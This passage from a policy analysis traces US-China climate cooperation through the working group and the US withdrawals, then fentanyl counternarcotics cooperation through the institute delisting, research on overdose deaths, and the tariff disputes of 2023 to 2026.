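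The Dubai decision went further on fossil fuels than the envoys had. It called for "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems", language that Kerry and Xie had not managed to get into their own text. The methane summit took place as planned.

### New envoys and new tariffs

Xie attended Kerry's private 80th birthday party during the Dubai conference. Weeks later, on 12 January 2024, China announced that Xie, who was 74, had retired, and Kerry said shortly afterwards that he would leave too. Liu Zhenmin, a former vice foreign minister, replaced Xie. Biden gave Kerry's work to John Podesta, a Democratic political strategist, who became senior adviser for international climate policy. The climate scholar Wang Yi told China Daily that the two countries might need a transitional period, but that the change would matter little in the long run because both still wanted better communication.

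That was about right for the rest of 2024. Tsinghua University's *Readout on Meeting of the U.S.-China Working Group on Enhancing Climate Action* describes a meeting that Podesta and Liu led in Washington on 8 and 9 May. Coal returned to the agenda in a limited way. The American side restated its aim of 100% clean electricity by 2035 and the Chinese side its plan to reduce coal consumption, and they agreed to step up discussions on how each could reach its own goal. They also planned technical work on measuring methane, on nitrous oxide from industry and on recycling standards.

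Five days after that meeting, Biden announced steep tariff increases on Chinese clean technology. The rate rose from 25% to 100% on electric vehicles, from 25% to 50% on solar cells, and from 7.5% to 25% on lithium-ion batteries for electric vehicles. Washington argued that Chinese subsidies had produced a glut of cheap goods that would destroy American manufacturers. Beijing called the tariffs protectionist and said they would slow the world's move to clean energy. This was substantive linkage, like the solar dispute of 2021, and the climate envoys had no authority over trade.

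Beijing objected but did not suspend the talks. The event for states, provinces and cities went ahead in Berkeley, California, at the end of May. The working group met again in Beijing from 4 to 6 September, which Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold meeting on enhancing climate action* (2024) describes as its second meeting. According to the American readout, distributed by Public (2024), four sub-groups had been exchanging technical and policy information on the energy transition, methane, the circular economy and local government. Deforestation, the fifth Sunnylands subject, had no sub-group, though the two sides discussed enforcing their import bans. Washington confirmed the tariff increases a week after the meeting.

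The channel's survival in 2024 is in some ways more impressive than its survival in 2021. Podesta and Liu lacked the 20 years of acquaintance that Kerry and Xie had relied on, and the shock directly concerned climate, the channel's own subject. But Biden and Xi had agreed at Woodside to steady relations, and Beijing treats a tariff as a lesser offence than an American politician's visit to Taiwan. Observers quoted by the Global Times praised the group as a vivid example of pragmatic cooperation, but it mostly produced more exchange of information. Neither readout contains a new emissions target or any mention of carbon capture.

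Some participants in a roundtable on local climate action on 6 September were probably already thinking about the American election. Podesta and Liu attended, along with the US ambassador and Zhao Chenxin, a vice chairman of China's economic planning agency, according to the University of Maryland's Center for Global Sustainability, which sent a delegation. China Policy's *PRC holds climate meeting with US at both national and sub-national level* suggested that the roundtable could be a safeguard in case Donald Trump returned to the presidency. Trump won in November, days before the two governments hosted a second methane summit at the UN conference in Azerbaijan.

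### The end of official cooperation

Trump took office on 20 January 2025, and a week later the United States gave formal notice that it was leaving the Paris Agreement. The withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, after the required year (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2025). The State Department closed its climate office and the Environmental Protection Agency stopped sending American emissions data to the UN, according to Gettysburg Connection, a local news site.

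The administration then went further than in Trump's first term. On 7 January 2026 it announced that the United States would leave 66 international organisations it considered "wasteful, ineffective, and harmful". The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* lists the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change among them. The Paris Agreement rests on this 1992 treaty. Another was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific body on climate change. Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean for climate* discusses whether a president acting alone may legally leave the convention. The United States gave formal notice on 27 February, and the withdrawal takes effect a year later, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026).

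The United States was therefore still a party to the convention when COP31 opened in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. It sent no official delegation for the second year in a row, according to a Chinese-language news report, CFi.CN's *美国继续缺席全球气候谈判* (2026). A White House spokesperson, Taylor Rogers, said the country was focusing on common sense and on supplies of cheap, reliable energy. Some supporters of climate action were glad of the absence, including Rachel Cleetus of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, who thought it better for this administration to stay away and called the United States a very unreliable partner. Xie had made much the same complaint about US reliability in Glasgow, after the first withdrawal from Paris.

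China continued its climate diplomacy with other partners. It met the European Union and Canada in June 2026, and its minister said cooperation must go on despite the American absence, according to Euronews' *Climate cooperation must go on despite US absence, Chinese minister says* (2026). But COP31 ended without a formal agreement, and China's foreign ministry said it was disappointed, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 26 November 2026* (2026).

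By then relations between Washington and Beijing had improved a good deal, but climate had not returned to the agenda. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which lists the results of Xi's September visit to Washington, includes tariff cuts, counternarcotics work, the AI Dialogue and two giant pandas for Zoo Atlanta, but nothing on climate.

Coal did come up at the summit, as an export. The White House said that China had agreed to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and again in 2028, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *China’s ‘10 million tonnes’ US coal bet is about more than energy* (2026) noted that Beijing had not confirmed the amount by the end of September. That minimum is about 2% of the coal that China imported in 2025 and 0.2% of what it mined. It is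 also less than China bought from the United States in 2024, when the working group was meeting and the total exceeded 12 million tonnes, according to Enerdata's *China agrees to import at least 10 Mt of US coal* (2026). The deal will do little to China's emissions, but it matters because the two governments now discuss coal as something to sell. In November they also joined Russia in a declaration on raising the output of refined fuels, though it set no amounts or dates.

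### Which commitments the governments carried out

| Sunnylands commitment | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Start the working group | Carried out in 2024, with two meetings; inactive under Trump |
| Methane summit at COP28 | Carried out, and repeated at COP29 |
| Event for states, provinces and cities by mid-2024 | Carried out in Berkeley |
| Policy dialogue on the circular economy | Carried out, through a sub-group and a forum in Beijing |
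| 2035 plans covering all gases | Carried out by China; the United States filed a plan, then abandoned it |
| 2035 plans in line with the Paris temperature goal | Doubtful for China; void for the United States |
| Power-sector emissions falling in the 2020s | Open until 2030 |
| At least five carbon-capture projects each | Due in 2030; no joint body is left to count them |

The governments did best on their commitments to hold meetings, which took little effort and had early dates. The 2035 plans are a better test of whether the statement changed anything. In December 2024, a month before leaving office, the Biden administration set a target of cutting emissions by 61–66% from 2005 levels. Trump's withdrawal from the Paris Agreement ended that target in practice, and the United States no longer has a national one.

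In September 2025, eight months after the American notice of withdrawal, Xi announced that China would cut its net greenhouse gas emissions by 7–10% from their peak by 2035. The target covers the whole economy and all greenhouse gases, so China met the terms on coverage of the commitment that analysts had valued most in 2023, even though the United States was withdrawing. But a cut of at most 10% from a later peak is hard to reconcile with the Dubai decision, which recognised that keeping warming to 1.5°C requires global emissions to fall 60% by 2035 from 2019 levels.

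China's behaviour supports Alex Wang's 2021 argument that the country's domestic climate policy does not depend on good relations with Washington. According to Carbon Brief, the International Energy Agency now expects Chinese energy-related emissions to peak before 2030 and then fall by 1.9 billion tonnes by 2035 under existing policies. Joint work, such as comparing methane measurements, stopped when the channel ended, but promises that each country could keep alone had a chance of surviving.

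### A halt and a lapse

The climate channel has failed twice, for different reasons. In August 2022 both governments still wanted to reduce emissions, but Beijing suspended the talks to punish Washington over Taiwan. Because rivalry had caused the suspension, better relations could restore the talks, and did so within a year. In January 2025 the US government stopped wanting to cooperate. Neither side appears to have announced a suspension, but the working group had no American leader and no American policy to discuss.

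Rivalry was probably not the real cause this time, although a trade war broke out in the same months. The administration left climate talks with every country, not just China. When relations recovered in 2026, the two governments reopened or extended their work on trade, drugs and military contacts, but not on climate. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, may have been right that climate cooperation cannot survive in a hostile relationship, but better relations were not enough to revive it.

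Compartmentalization was designed to keep disputes such as Taiwan out of methane meetings. It sometimes does, but it works only if both governments want to meet. Yaqi Li argues in China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* that climate cooperation relied on sponsorship by national leaders and shrank when Trump withdrew it in his first term. Sunnylands gave the channel sub-groups and a work plan, but the two executives created these, and no treaty or act of Congress required a new president to continue them.

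Cooperation between the local governments that met in Beijing in 2024 has lasted better. Gina McCarthy, the former Biden adviser, led 120 Americans to the conference in Antalya, including mayors, state governors and business leaders. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, was due to join them. Kerry said before the conference that other countries would welcome the United States back under a different president if it returned without arrogance. In the meantime, a governor can exchange information with a Chinese province on batteries or landfill gas, but cannot set an American emissions target or negotiate for the country at the UN.

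## The counternarcotics working group, 2023 to 2024

Beijing suspended counternarcotics cooperation and climate talks on the same day in August 2022. Both later resumed. Kerry had refused to trade anything for progress on climate, but in November 2023 Washington lifted a sanction on a Chinese police institute to get Beijing's help with fentanyl.

### From Chinese chemicals to American users

Most of the fentanyl that kills Americans begins as precursor chemicals from Chinese companies. Mexican criminal groups buy these chemicals, turn them into powder or pills in hidden laboratories, and smuggle the drug across the border. Some precursors go straight to the United States. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Amarvel Biotech, a manufacturer in Wuhan, shipped hundreds of kilograms to the United States disguised as everyday goods and took payment in cryptocurrency. Much of the profit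 also passes through Chinese networks. Their launderers collect drug dollars in American cities, pay the traffickers an equal sum in Mexico, and sell the dollars to Chinese customers who want to move more money abroad than Beijing's currency rules allow. In August 2026, one Chinese launderer of drug money received 15 years in prison, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) announced in *Prolific Chinese Money Launderer Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison* (2026).

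Chinese suppliers used to make finished fentanyl and mail it to buyers. If Beijing banned one version, a chemist could alter the molecule slightly and sell the result legally. On 1 April 2019 China announced that it would control all fentanyl-related substances as a class, a step its government describes in a white paper excerpted in Pekingnology's *China's White Paper on Controlling Fentanyl*. American officials credited the change with a drastic fall in seizures of fentanyl shipments from China. Mexican groups then began making the drug from Chinese ingredients.

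Precursors are harder to control than fentanyl itself. Many have legitimate uses, and producers who cannot get one chemical look for a substitute. At a White House briefing in January 2024, an official said the fentanyl listing had shut down the trade in a single drug, but precursors were a much harder problem. The official said new suppliers would keep appearing, so sharing information about them and making sure China acted on it would be "a continual process", which is a good reason to have a standing channel.

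### The police institute and the June 2023 tip

In May 2020 the US Commerce Department put the Institute of Forensic Science on the Entity List, accusing it of complicity in abuses against Uyghurs and other minorities. The institute belongs to the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police, and includes the National Narcotics Laboratory. *US' entity list revisions a step towards bilateral cooperation* (Yang, 2023) quotes Hua Zhendong, an official at the laboratory, as saying that it had helped to work out the legal definition of fentanyl-related substances. Hua said American members of Congress and DEA delegations had visited before the sanctions and praised its work.

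China appeared to back away from further counternarcotics cooperation after the listing, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023). The channel was therefore already weak when Beijing suspended it over Pelosi's trip to Taiwan. In 2022, Ambassador Qin Gang called it "shocking" that Washington would sanction an institute he considered essential while complaining that China did too little about fentanyl, according to Reuters' *Biden removes sanctions from Chinese institute in push for fentanyl help* (2023).

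Some police contact continued during the suspension. In June 2023 the DEA told the Ministry of Public Security about the arrest of a Chinese national on charges of trafficking sensitive chemicals. The ministry referred the case to police in Hubei province, whose inquiries led to a man surnamed Xia and his son. The two had used several shell companies to advertise chemicals online and ship them abroad. On 14 August 2026 a court in Wuhan sentenced the father to six years in prison and the son to five and a half, according to Global Times' *2 individuals sentenced in China for illegal sale of controlled stimulants* (2026).

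The United States also charged eight Chinese nationals and four Chinese companies over fentanyl precursors in June 2023, and China's foreign ministry called the indictments "completely illegal", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Fentanyl ingredient trafficking lands Chinese exec 25 years in jail* (2025). It is unclear whether the tip concerned one of those defendants. Either way, Chinese police were willing to receive American information while their government was publicly condemning American prosecutions. They could also use a mechanism for exchanging drug intelligence that the two countries have had since 2002, though it had met only 11 times by February 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese court sentences men in case solved through China-U.S. counternarcotics cooperation* (2026).

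The case is weaker evidence of cooperation than Chinese state media suggest. Xia and his son kept selling until July 2024, more than a year after the tip and eight months after the two presidents restored cooperation. The court convicted them of illegally selling controlled stimulants in 123 transactions worth about $235,000. They had also exported large quantities of precursors that were not on China's control list, and the reported convictions do not cover those exports. American police could pass on a name during the suspension, but getting Beijing to schedule more chemicals required a political agreement.

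### How Washington got the talks back

In October 2023 US senators visited Beijing and pressed the fentanyl issue. Chinese officials expressed sympathy for the victims but refused to discuss cooperation unless Washington lifted the sanctions on the institute, according to AP's *U.S. and China commit to tackling fentanyl trafficking* (2024). The Biden administration quietly agreed to lift them.

The Commerce Department removed the institute from the Entity List on 16 November, the day after the Woodside summit. The formal notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List Removal* (2023), gives no reason. Its docket number appears to carry the date 14 November, which would mean that officials had prepared it before the presidents met. Removal required a unanimous vote of the departments on the committee that manages the list, but adding a name requires only a majority, so under these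 rules it would be easier to put the institute back than it was to remove it.

Yang's (2023) *Narcotics body urges compliance after sanctions lifted* reports that China's top narcotics authority quickly told Chinese companies to operate strictly within the law. The Congressional Research Service (2024) writes that the delisting happened "in parallel" with the summit agreement. Bloomberg's *China and US Start Working Group to Combat Flood of Fentanyl* more bluntly describes the delisting as made in return for Beijing's promise to clamp down on the trade.

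### A concession or an obstacle removed

Both governments were reluctant to call this a bargain. Matthew Miller, the State Department spokesperson, said the listing had been "a barrier" to cooperation and that lifting it was appropriate given what China was willing to do about precursors. He also spoke of "tough decisions", according to *US Lifts Sanctions on Chinese Institute to Seek Fentanyl Cooperation* (Ching, 2023). Beijing presented the move as correcting an American mistake. The headline of *US removes Chinese institutions from 'Entity List' over narcotics* (Yu, 2023) describes Washington as rectifying "its errors". Wang Yi said in a January 2024 speech, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, that the working group would start "after the removal of the obstacle of unilateral sanctions".

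American critics saw the deal as a bad concession. At a House hearing soon afterwards, Matthew Axelrod of the Commerce Department called the listing an "impediment" to getting China's help. Cory Mills, a Republican congressman, replied that the deal set a "dangerous precedent" for foreign governments that refuse to engage until they get what they want. He asked whether Washington would next have to take Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, off the list in exchange for support on climate change, according to the South China Morning Post's *China ‘not willing’ to cooperate on fentanyl crisis*.

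Four Republican senators, including J.D. Vance, who became vice president in 2025, wanted the institute relisted. In a letter that Senator Bill Hagerty's office published in *Hagerty, Blackburn, Britt, Vance Urge Biden Admin to Return China Lab* (2023), they argued that Washington should lift sanctions only after China had stopped the production of precursors. Rayhan Asat, a Uyghur human rights lawyer, accepted that the fentanyl trade was a grave threat but told Ching that the treatment of the Uyghurs was "a matter of bipartisan concern, as well".

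Beijing had a better argument for this demand than for most of those it made of Kerry in Tianjin. A drug laboratory that cannot buy American equipment is less useful to a joint drug campaign, so the linkage was partly substantive. But Chinese police did not need the laboratory's equipment to answer American enquiries or close a company. Beijing also refused even to discuss cooperation until the sanctions were lifted, which is tactical linkage. The delisting removed an obstacle, but it was also a concession to get talks started.

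Washington gave up fairly little, a single listing that it could restore, and China began to act within weeks. The damage to American credibility on human rights is harder to measure, because the committee had listed the institute over abuses in Xinjiang and removed it without publishing any finding that the abuses had stopped. The officials who testified said they had weighed human rights along with fentanyl. Mills's worry about precedent was reasonable, since Beijing had seen that it could withhold cooperation on one subject and get a sanction lifted.

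### How the group was set up

The Counternarcotics Working Group brought together police, customs and treasury officials, most of whom already dealt with the drug trade, whereas the climate channel had grown out of a friendship between two envoys. Jennifer Daskal, the deputy homeland security adviser at the White House, led the American side at the first meeting, in Beijing on 30 January 2024, and smaller groups continued the talks the next day. The delegation included Anne Milgram, the head of the DEA, and Troy Miller, the acting head of Customs and Border Protection. Wang Xiaohong, China's minister of public security, received the delegation and inaugurated the working group, according to *China-US Counternarcotics Working Group inaugurated in Beijing on Tuesday* (Yang, 2024).

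The White House readout of the second senior meeting, in Washington on 31 July 2024, names the agencies on both sides:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders in July 2024 | Sarah Beran and Tiffany Eppelheimer, National Security Council | Wei Xiaojun, head of the Narcotics Control Bureau |
| Police | Justice Department, including the DEA; Homeland Security Investigations; Postal Inspection Service | Ministry of Public Security |
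| Customs and trade | Customs and Border Protection | General Administration of Customs; Ministry of Commerce |
| Finance | Treasury | None named |
| Diplomacy and drug policy | State Department; Office of National Drug Control Policy | None named |

The agenda covered law enforcement, illicit finance, the scheduling of drugs and precursors, the diversion of legal chemicals to traffickers, new threats, and work in international bodies. The two sides had also discussed pill presses in January. The readout names no Chinese bank regulator, although disrupting the traffickers' finances was one of the main subjects.

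American officials wanted Chinese companies to know their customers and label their goods properly. They hoped China would eventually find suspicious sellers without waiting for American tips, such as companies advertising very large amounts of chemicals with little commercial value. At the January briefing, an official said China was already doing some of this and that Washington would like "to see more of all of it". Lower-ranking officials also met regularly between the formal sessions.

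Wang Xiaohong said in Beijing that China's terms were mutual respect, managing differences and mutually beneficial cooperation. This was a milder version of what Wang Yi had told Kerry in 2021, and it still left room to stop work if relations worsened. But the group's July 2024 meeting went ahead even though Biden had raised tariffs on Chinese clean technology in May, the one obvious shock of the group's first months.

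### Results in 2024

In November 2023, before the group first met, China warned its chemical industry to obey the laws on precursors. Officials in Washington expected the warning to have an effect because a similar notice in 2019 had preceded the drop in fentanyl shipments. Around the time of the summit and in the following months, Chinese authorities acted against suppliers of synthetic drugs and precursors, and American officials saw companies shut down and international payment accounts blocked. According to the January briefing, this was China's first law enforcement action against such sellers since 2017. China also reported 145 incidents to a database run by the International Narcotics Control Board, a UN-backed body, after sending it nothing for almost three years.

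The clearest joint result was a money-laundering case. On 18 June 2024 the US Justice Department announced charges in Los Angeles against members of the Sinaloa cartel and a Chinese underground banking network for allegedly laundering more than $50 million in drug money. At the same time, China's police said they had arrested a suspect in the case after receiving information from the United States. At its July meeting, the group reviewed "recent arrests" as a sign of progress.

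Days after that meeting, China announced that it would schedule three fentanyl precursors from 1 September: 4-AP, 1-boc-4-AP and norfentanyl. The UN had put them under international control in 2022, so China was fulfilling an obligation it had had for about two years. American officials had asked in July for faster scheduling.

China had made about 300 arrests and restricted 55 more substances since Woodside, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China played big role in reducing opioid deaths, research suggests* (2026). The Chinese embassy told the newspaper that the authorities had also shut down 286 companies, made more than 500 others delete information about chemical sales and removed some 160,000 advertisements between October 2023 and August 2025. Outsiders cannot easily check these totals or tell how many of the companies reopened under other names. An employee of a chemical manufacturer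 in Hubei told the Inquirer that some firms had left the business after 2023. The employee said that their own company still sold controlled chemicals, though not many, and that "it's not much trouble to do that".

Some in Congress thought Beijing was still encouraging the trade. In April 2024 the bipartisan House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party accused China of subsidising exports of precursors and other synthetic drugs by refunding value-added tax on them. The committee said some of the drugs were illegal in China itself. The Chinese embassy replied that China was sincere about cooperation, had no fentanyl problem and had not caused the American crisis. China refunds this tax on most exported goods, so a rebate alone is not evidence that Beijing wanted to promote drug sales. But the embassy did not explain in its reply why illegal drugs would qualify, and China could end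 such rebates without an agreement with Washington.

### Overdose deaths and the supply-shock theory

American overdose deaths have fallen steeply since 2023. Opioids killed 81,250 people in 2022, 79,002 in 2023 and 53,772 in 2024, according to Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) figures cited in *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions*. A partial count for 2025 is 39,931. The latest CDC estimates show that deaths from all drugs fell by 12% in the year to March 2026, although reported deaths rose in 430 counties (Jennings, 2026, *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*).

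In a January 2026 paper in *Science*, *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues argued that a shortage of the drug helped to cause the fall and that Chinese government action might explain the shortage. The purity of the fentanyl powder that the DEA tested fell by about half between May 2023 and the end of 2024, and seizures declined. The share of fentanyl posts on Reddit that mentioned a shortage rose by roughly 1,400%.

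Deaths also fell in Canada, which has very different drug policies. Canadian producers make much of the country's fentanyl and Mexican groups supply the United States, but both buy precursors from China, so a cause in China could explain both declines. But the researchers called conclusions about Chinese policy "inherently speculative" because Beijing discloses so little, according to the Washington Examiner's *Reduced fentanyl supply likely contributed to drop in US overdoses*. The DEA's 2025 threat assessment also pointed to China, reporting signs that Mexican cartels were having trouble getting key precursors and that some Chinese suppliers had become wary of selling controlled ones abroad.

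The dates are a problem for the theory because deaths began to fall in mid-2023, several months before the Woodside summit. Keith Humphreys, who co-wrote the paper, suggested that China might have started its crackdown before announcing it. Vanda Felbab-Brown of the Brookings Institution doubted this, because relations were tense at the time and Beijing would have wanted to publicise its enforcement. The White House officials who briefed reporters in January 2024 also dated China's action to around the time of the summit.

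Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues tested the purity argument in *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline* (September 2026) by comparing the DEA's national purity figures with death rates in four regions. If purity were driving deaths, death rates should have risen when purity rose, but they did so only in the West.

| Region | Change in fentanyl death rate, July 2022 to September 2023 (purity doubled) | Change, October 2023 to September 2024 (purity more than halved) |
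|---|---|---|
| Midwest | −45.4% | −47.5% |
| Northeast | −20.3% | −48.8% |
| South | −15.1% | −46.5% |
| West | +9.0% | −44.2% |

The *Science* paper reported a correlation of 0.37 between purity and deaths, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. But two series that rise and fall over the same years will often correlate even if neither affects the other. Dasgupta and colleagues showed this with consumer price inflation, which had a correlation of 0.63 with overdose deaths. They then removed the trend and month-to-month momentum from each series. Nationally, a weak association between purity and deaths remained over the full period. Regionally, the association was statistically significant only in the Northeast and Midwest, and only while purity was falling.

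This re-examination covers two periods of only 15 and 12 months, too short to detect a modest effect reliably. The purity figures are also doubtful, because the DEA concentrated on large wholesale seizures in 2023 and 2024, and those tend to be purer than what users buy. These doubts weaken the original claim but also make it hard to rule out a real shortage in particular places, which Dasgupta and colleagues accept may have happened.

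Other research suggests a smaller role for supply. *Proportion of Fentanyl Reports in Illicit Drug Seizures and Opioid Mortality* found that fentanyl's share of drug seizures fell from 28.8% to 23.2% between winter 2022 and autumn 2024. That fall was associated with about 340 fewer deaths a month, or 9.2% of the total decline in deaths. The decline in deaths also appeared to begin on the East Coast and move west, whereas a sudden shortage of Chinese chemicals would probably have affected the whole country at about the same time. Researchers have proposed other causes, including wider distribution of naloxone (a medicine that reverses overdoses), better access to treatment, more cautious drug use, fewer new users and recovery from the pandemic.

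Chinese controls therefore probably did not start the fall in deaths, but they may have sped it up from late 2023, when the crackdown was under way and purity was dropping. Nobody has reliably estimated how many lives they saved. The arrests and newly scheduled chemicals are better evidence of what the working group achieved, because officials can trace at least some of them to American requests.

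## Fentanyl cooperation under tariffs, 2025 to 2026

The Biden administration lifted a sanction to start talks on fentanyl. President Trump instead made Chinese companies' access to the American market depend on what Beijing did about the drug. On 7 January 2025 Wang Xiaohong told Rahul Gupta, the outgoing head of White House drug policy, that cooperation had made progress over the past year, according to Xinhua's *Progress made in China-U.S. drug control cooperation over past year* (2025). Less than four weeks later Trump ordered a tariff on Chinese goods, saying China had not done enough to stop the fentanyl trade.

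### Tariffs and retaliation, February to July 2025

The tariff took effect on 4 February. It began at 10% on most Chinese imports, according to *The Supreme Court Update* by Brantingham, Blodger and colleagues (2026), and a second order on 3 March raised it to 20%. Trump relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets a president regulate commerce during a national emergency with a foreign cause. No earlier president had used it to impose tariffs.

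The tariffs were a form of tactical linkage. A duty on toys or furniture does not directly affect a chemical broker in Wuhan. It works only if Beijing decides that the cost to all its exporters justifies a crackdown on a few of them. In testimony to a House subcommittee, *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis*, Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2026) called tariffs "blunt instruments" because they do not identify suppliers, shipping routes or laundering networks.

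China retaliated from 4 March with tariffs on American farm goods, including soybeans, corn, wheat, pork, beef and dairy products, and put some American companies on its own trade blacklists. In the same week it published the white paper on fentanyl, which rejected what Beijing saw as American blame-shifting. According to the paper, five Chinese companies had permission to make fentanyl medicines, and the country exported less than 10 kilograms of them in 2023, none to North America. Those figures are largely irrelevant, as Liu observed, because the illegal trade depends on precursors, not licensed medicine. But Beijing had some grounds for resenting the accusation, since the State Department has said it has no evidence that the Chinese government deliberately directs drug shipments to the United States.

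The white paper also claimed more than 100 exchanges of information with American agencies since 2024, but US readouts give too little detail to confirm that number. At least one exchange led to a seizure in the month of the first tariff, when Chinese drug police and the coast guard used DEA intelligence to capture seven suspects and more than 4,900 kilograms of methamphetamine in the South China Sea (Yang, 2025, *China, US deepen anti-narcotics cooperation after leaders' Busan meeting*).

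Beijing suspended drug cooperation in 2022 over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, but it does not appear to have announced a suspension in 2025. It had less need to, since it could retaliate with its own tariffs. Suspending police cooperation would also have strengthened Trump's case that China was not helping.

By April the two countries were in a much wider tariff war. They called a truce in Geneva on 12 May, and each agreed to lower its tariffs by 115 percentage points. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025) shows that the truce left the fentanyl dispute almost unchanged. The United States kept the 20% fentanyl tariff. China withdrew only the retaliatory tariffs it had announced since 4 April, so its March duties on farm goods also remained. The White House said both countries would take "aggressive actions" against the flow of precursors.

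In late June, China announced that it would schedule two more precursors, 4-piperidone and 1-boc-4-piperidone, from 20 July. The truce probably did not cause this, because the white paper had already described the work as under way in March.

### The drug terms of the South Korea deal

Trump and Xi met in Busan on 30 October 2025. Under the deal set out in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), the United States would cut the fentanyl tariff from 20% to 10% on 10 November. In return, China would stop shipping "certain designated chemicals" to North America and strictly control exports of some others worldwide. It would also suspend the farm tariffs it had imposed since March.

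The drug terms were a small part of a large package. China agreed to buy at least 12 million tonnes of American soybeans by the end of the year and to suspend new export controls on rare earths, a group of metals that many electronic and military products need. The United States agreed to suspend for one year a rule that extended its export restrictions to affiliates of companies it had already listed. Such a package has the same weakness as the two-issue bargain in Musgrave's model. If either side feels cheated over rare earths or soybeans, it can hold back on precursors.

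Within two weeks, China added 13 precursor chemicals to a special export control list and extended the list's coverage to the United States, Canada and Mexico. It had previously covered only Afghanistan, Laos and Myanmar, according to Fulcrum's *Sino-US Action Against Drugs Keeps Functional Cooperation High* (2026), by Zha Daojiong of Peking University. A Chinese company needs a government permit to sell one of the chemicals to a listed country, and the authorities release the goods only after their counterparts in the destination country approve. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. maintain close counter-narcotics communication, cooperation* (2026), Wei Xiaojun, the head of China's Narcotics Control Bureau, presented the change as a response to traffickers' use of chemicals that China had not scheduled.

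A permit requirement is weaker than the halt in shipments that the White House had described, though a trafficker is unlikely to get a foreign government's approval. The larger gap is that exporters do not need the same permission to send these chemicals elsewhere, so a buyer could order them through a third country. A seller can also lie about what is in the parcel, as Amarvel Biotech did. The controls therefore depend heavily on customs inspections. China says it has tightened customs and postal checks and has twice warned exporters to obey the law, according to China Daily's *China, US keeping drug control on a steady track* (2026).

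FBI Director Kash Patel visited Chinese police officials in 2025 and said in November that Beijing had agreed to a plan to stop fentanyl-related chemicals. Liu found this hard to assess because neither government had published a timetable, an enforcement mechanism or a way to measure results.

### What became of the 2024 working group

The interagency group that first met in January 2024 seems to have lapsed under its old name. Neither government appears to have announced a senior meeting of it after Trump took office. After the Busan summit, a headline in The Standard's *Trump tries old tactic with China on fentanyl* referred to a new "working group". Newsgd reported China's Ministry of Public Security as saying that the two countries had set up cross-departmental anti-drug task forces. Yang reported in early December 2025 that "interagency counternarcotics teams" had recently held a video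 conference. The new teams may be the old group under another name, but the Newsgd and Yang articles mention the 2024 group only as part of the history of cooperation and don't connect the two.

Two police channels are easier to trace. The FBI and the Ministry of Public Security set up their own counternarcotics working group in January 2026. The intelligence exchange, which dates from 2002, met in Colorado Springs from 10 to 12 February. The DEA's *U.S. Drug Enforcement Administration and the People's Republic of China* (2026) lists prosecutors, customs officers and provincial police among those attending. The People's Bank of China, the central bank, also sent representatives. This was an advance on the July 2024 meeting, since the American readout of that meeting mentioned no Chinese financial regulator. The DEA said the two sides had agreed on "concrete next steps" but did not publish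 them.

The DEA had led almost all of this work on the American side because it has offices across the United States. The FBI group gave Chinese police a second direct contact. It is one of four groups the bureau now has with the ministry, and the others cover online fraud, violent crimes against children, and fugitives, according to Yuyuan Tantian's *禁毒合作写入成果共识，中美还可以做更多事* (2026), a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster.

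White House staff had led the American side of the 2024 group, so the group, like the climate group, was vulnerable to a change of president. The DEA, the FBI and the Chinese ministry still had cases to solve after the election. Their contacts were narrower than the 2024 group's but did not depend on the same officials staying in office.

### The Supreme Court removes the tariff

On 20 February 2026, eight days after the Colorado meeting ended, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the 1977 law, known as IEEPA, does not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote, "IEEPA contains no reference to tariffs or duties." The decision covered the fentanyl tariffs on China, Canada and Mexico as well as the broader "reciprocal" tariffs on most countries, according to Howe (2026), in *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs*.

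Trump ended the duties the same day with an order published in the Federal Register as *Ending Certain Tariff Actions* (2026). The order left in force the national emergency over fentanyl and any non-tariff measures under it. The US stopped collecting the duties on 24 February, ending a 10% fentanyl tariff and a 10% reciprocal tariff on Chinese goods, according to *US Ends IEEPA Tariffs Including Fentanyl and Reciprocal Duties* (2026).

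New tariffs replaced them on other legal grounds. A 10% import duty began on 24 February under a provision for international payments problems, which generally limits such duties to 150 days. Morgan Lewis' *US Administration Rebuilds Global Tariff Program Under Section 301* (2026) reports that this duty expired on 24 July, as new duties took effect under Section 301, a law against unfair foreign trade practices. The new rate for China was 12.5%. The official reason was that China and 59 other trading partners did too little to keep out goods made with forced labour, according to CSIS's *Section 301 Tariffs and China* (2026), which misdates the court's ruling to April.

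After February, Beijing could no longer get a lower fentanyl tariff by controlling more chemicals. It kept adding controls anyway, which suggests that the tariff was not the only thing sustaining cooperation. In May 2026, shortly after Trump visited Beijing, China put three more precursors on the North American list. It added another two on 22 September, days before Xi's visit to Washington, according to ABC News' *China expands export control on drug precursors ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Fortune's *China tightens controls on fentanyl-making chemicals shipped to the U.S* (2026) reported that this brought the total to 18.

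| Date | US fentanyl tariff on Chinese goods | Chinese action on precursors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 February 2025 | 10% | None announced |
| March 2025 | 20% | White paper says controls on two more are in preparation |
| 20 July 2025 | 20% | Schedules those two |
| November 2025 | 10% | Requires permits to export 13 chemicals to North America |
| 24 February 2026 | None | None announced |
| May 2026 | None | Adds three chemicals to the permit list |
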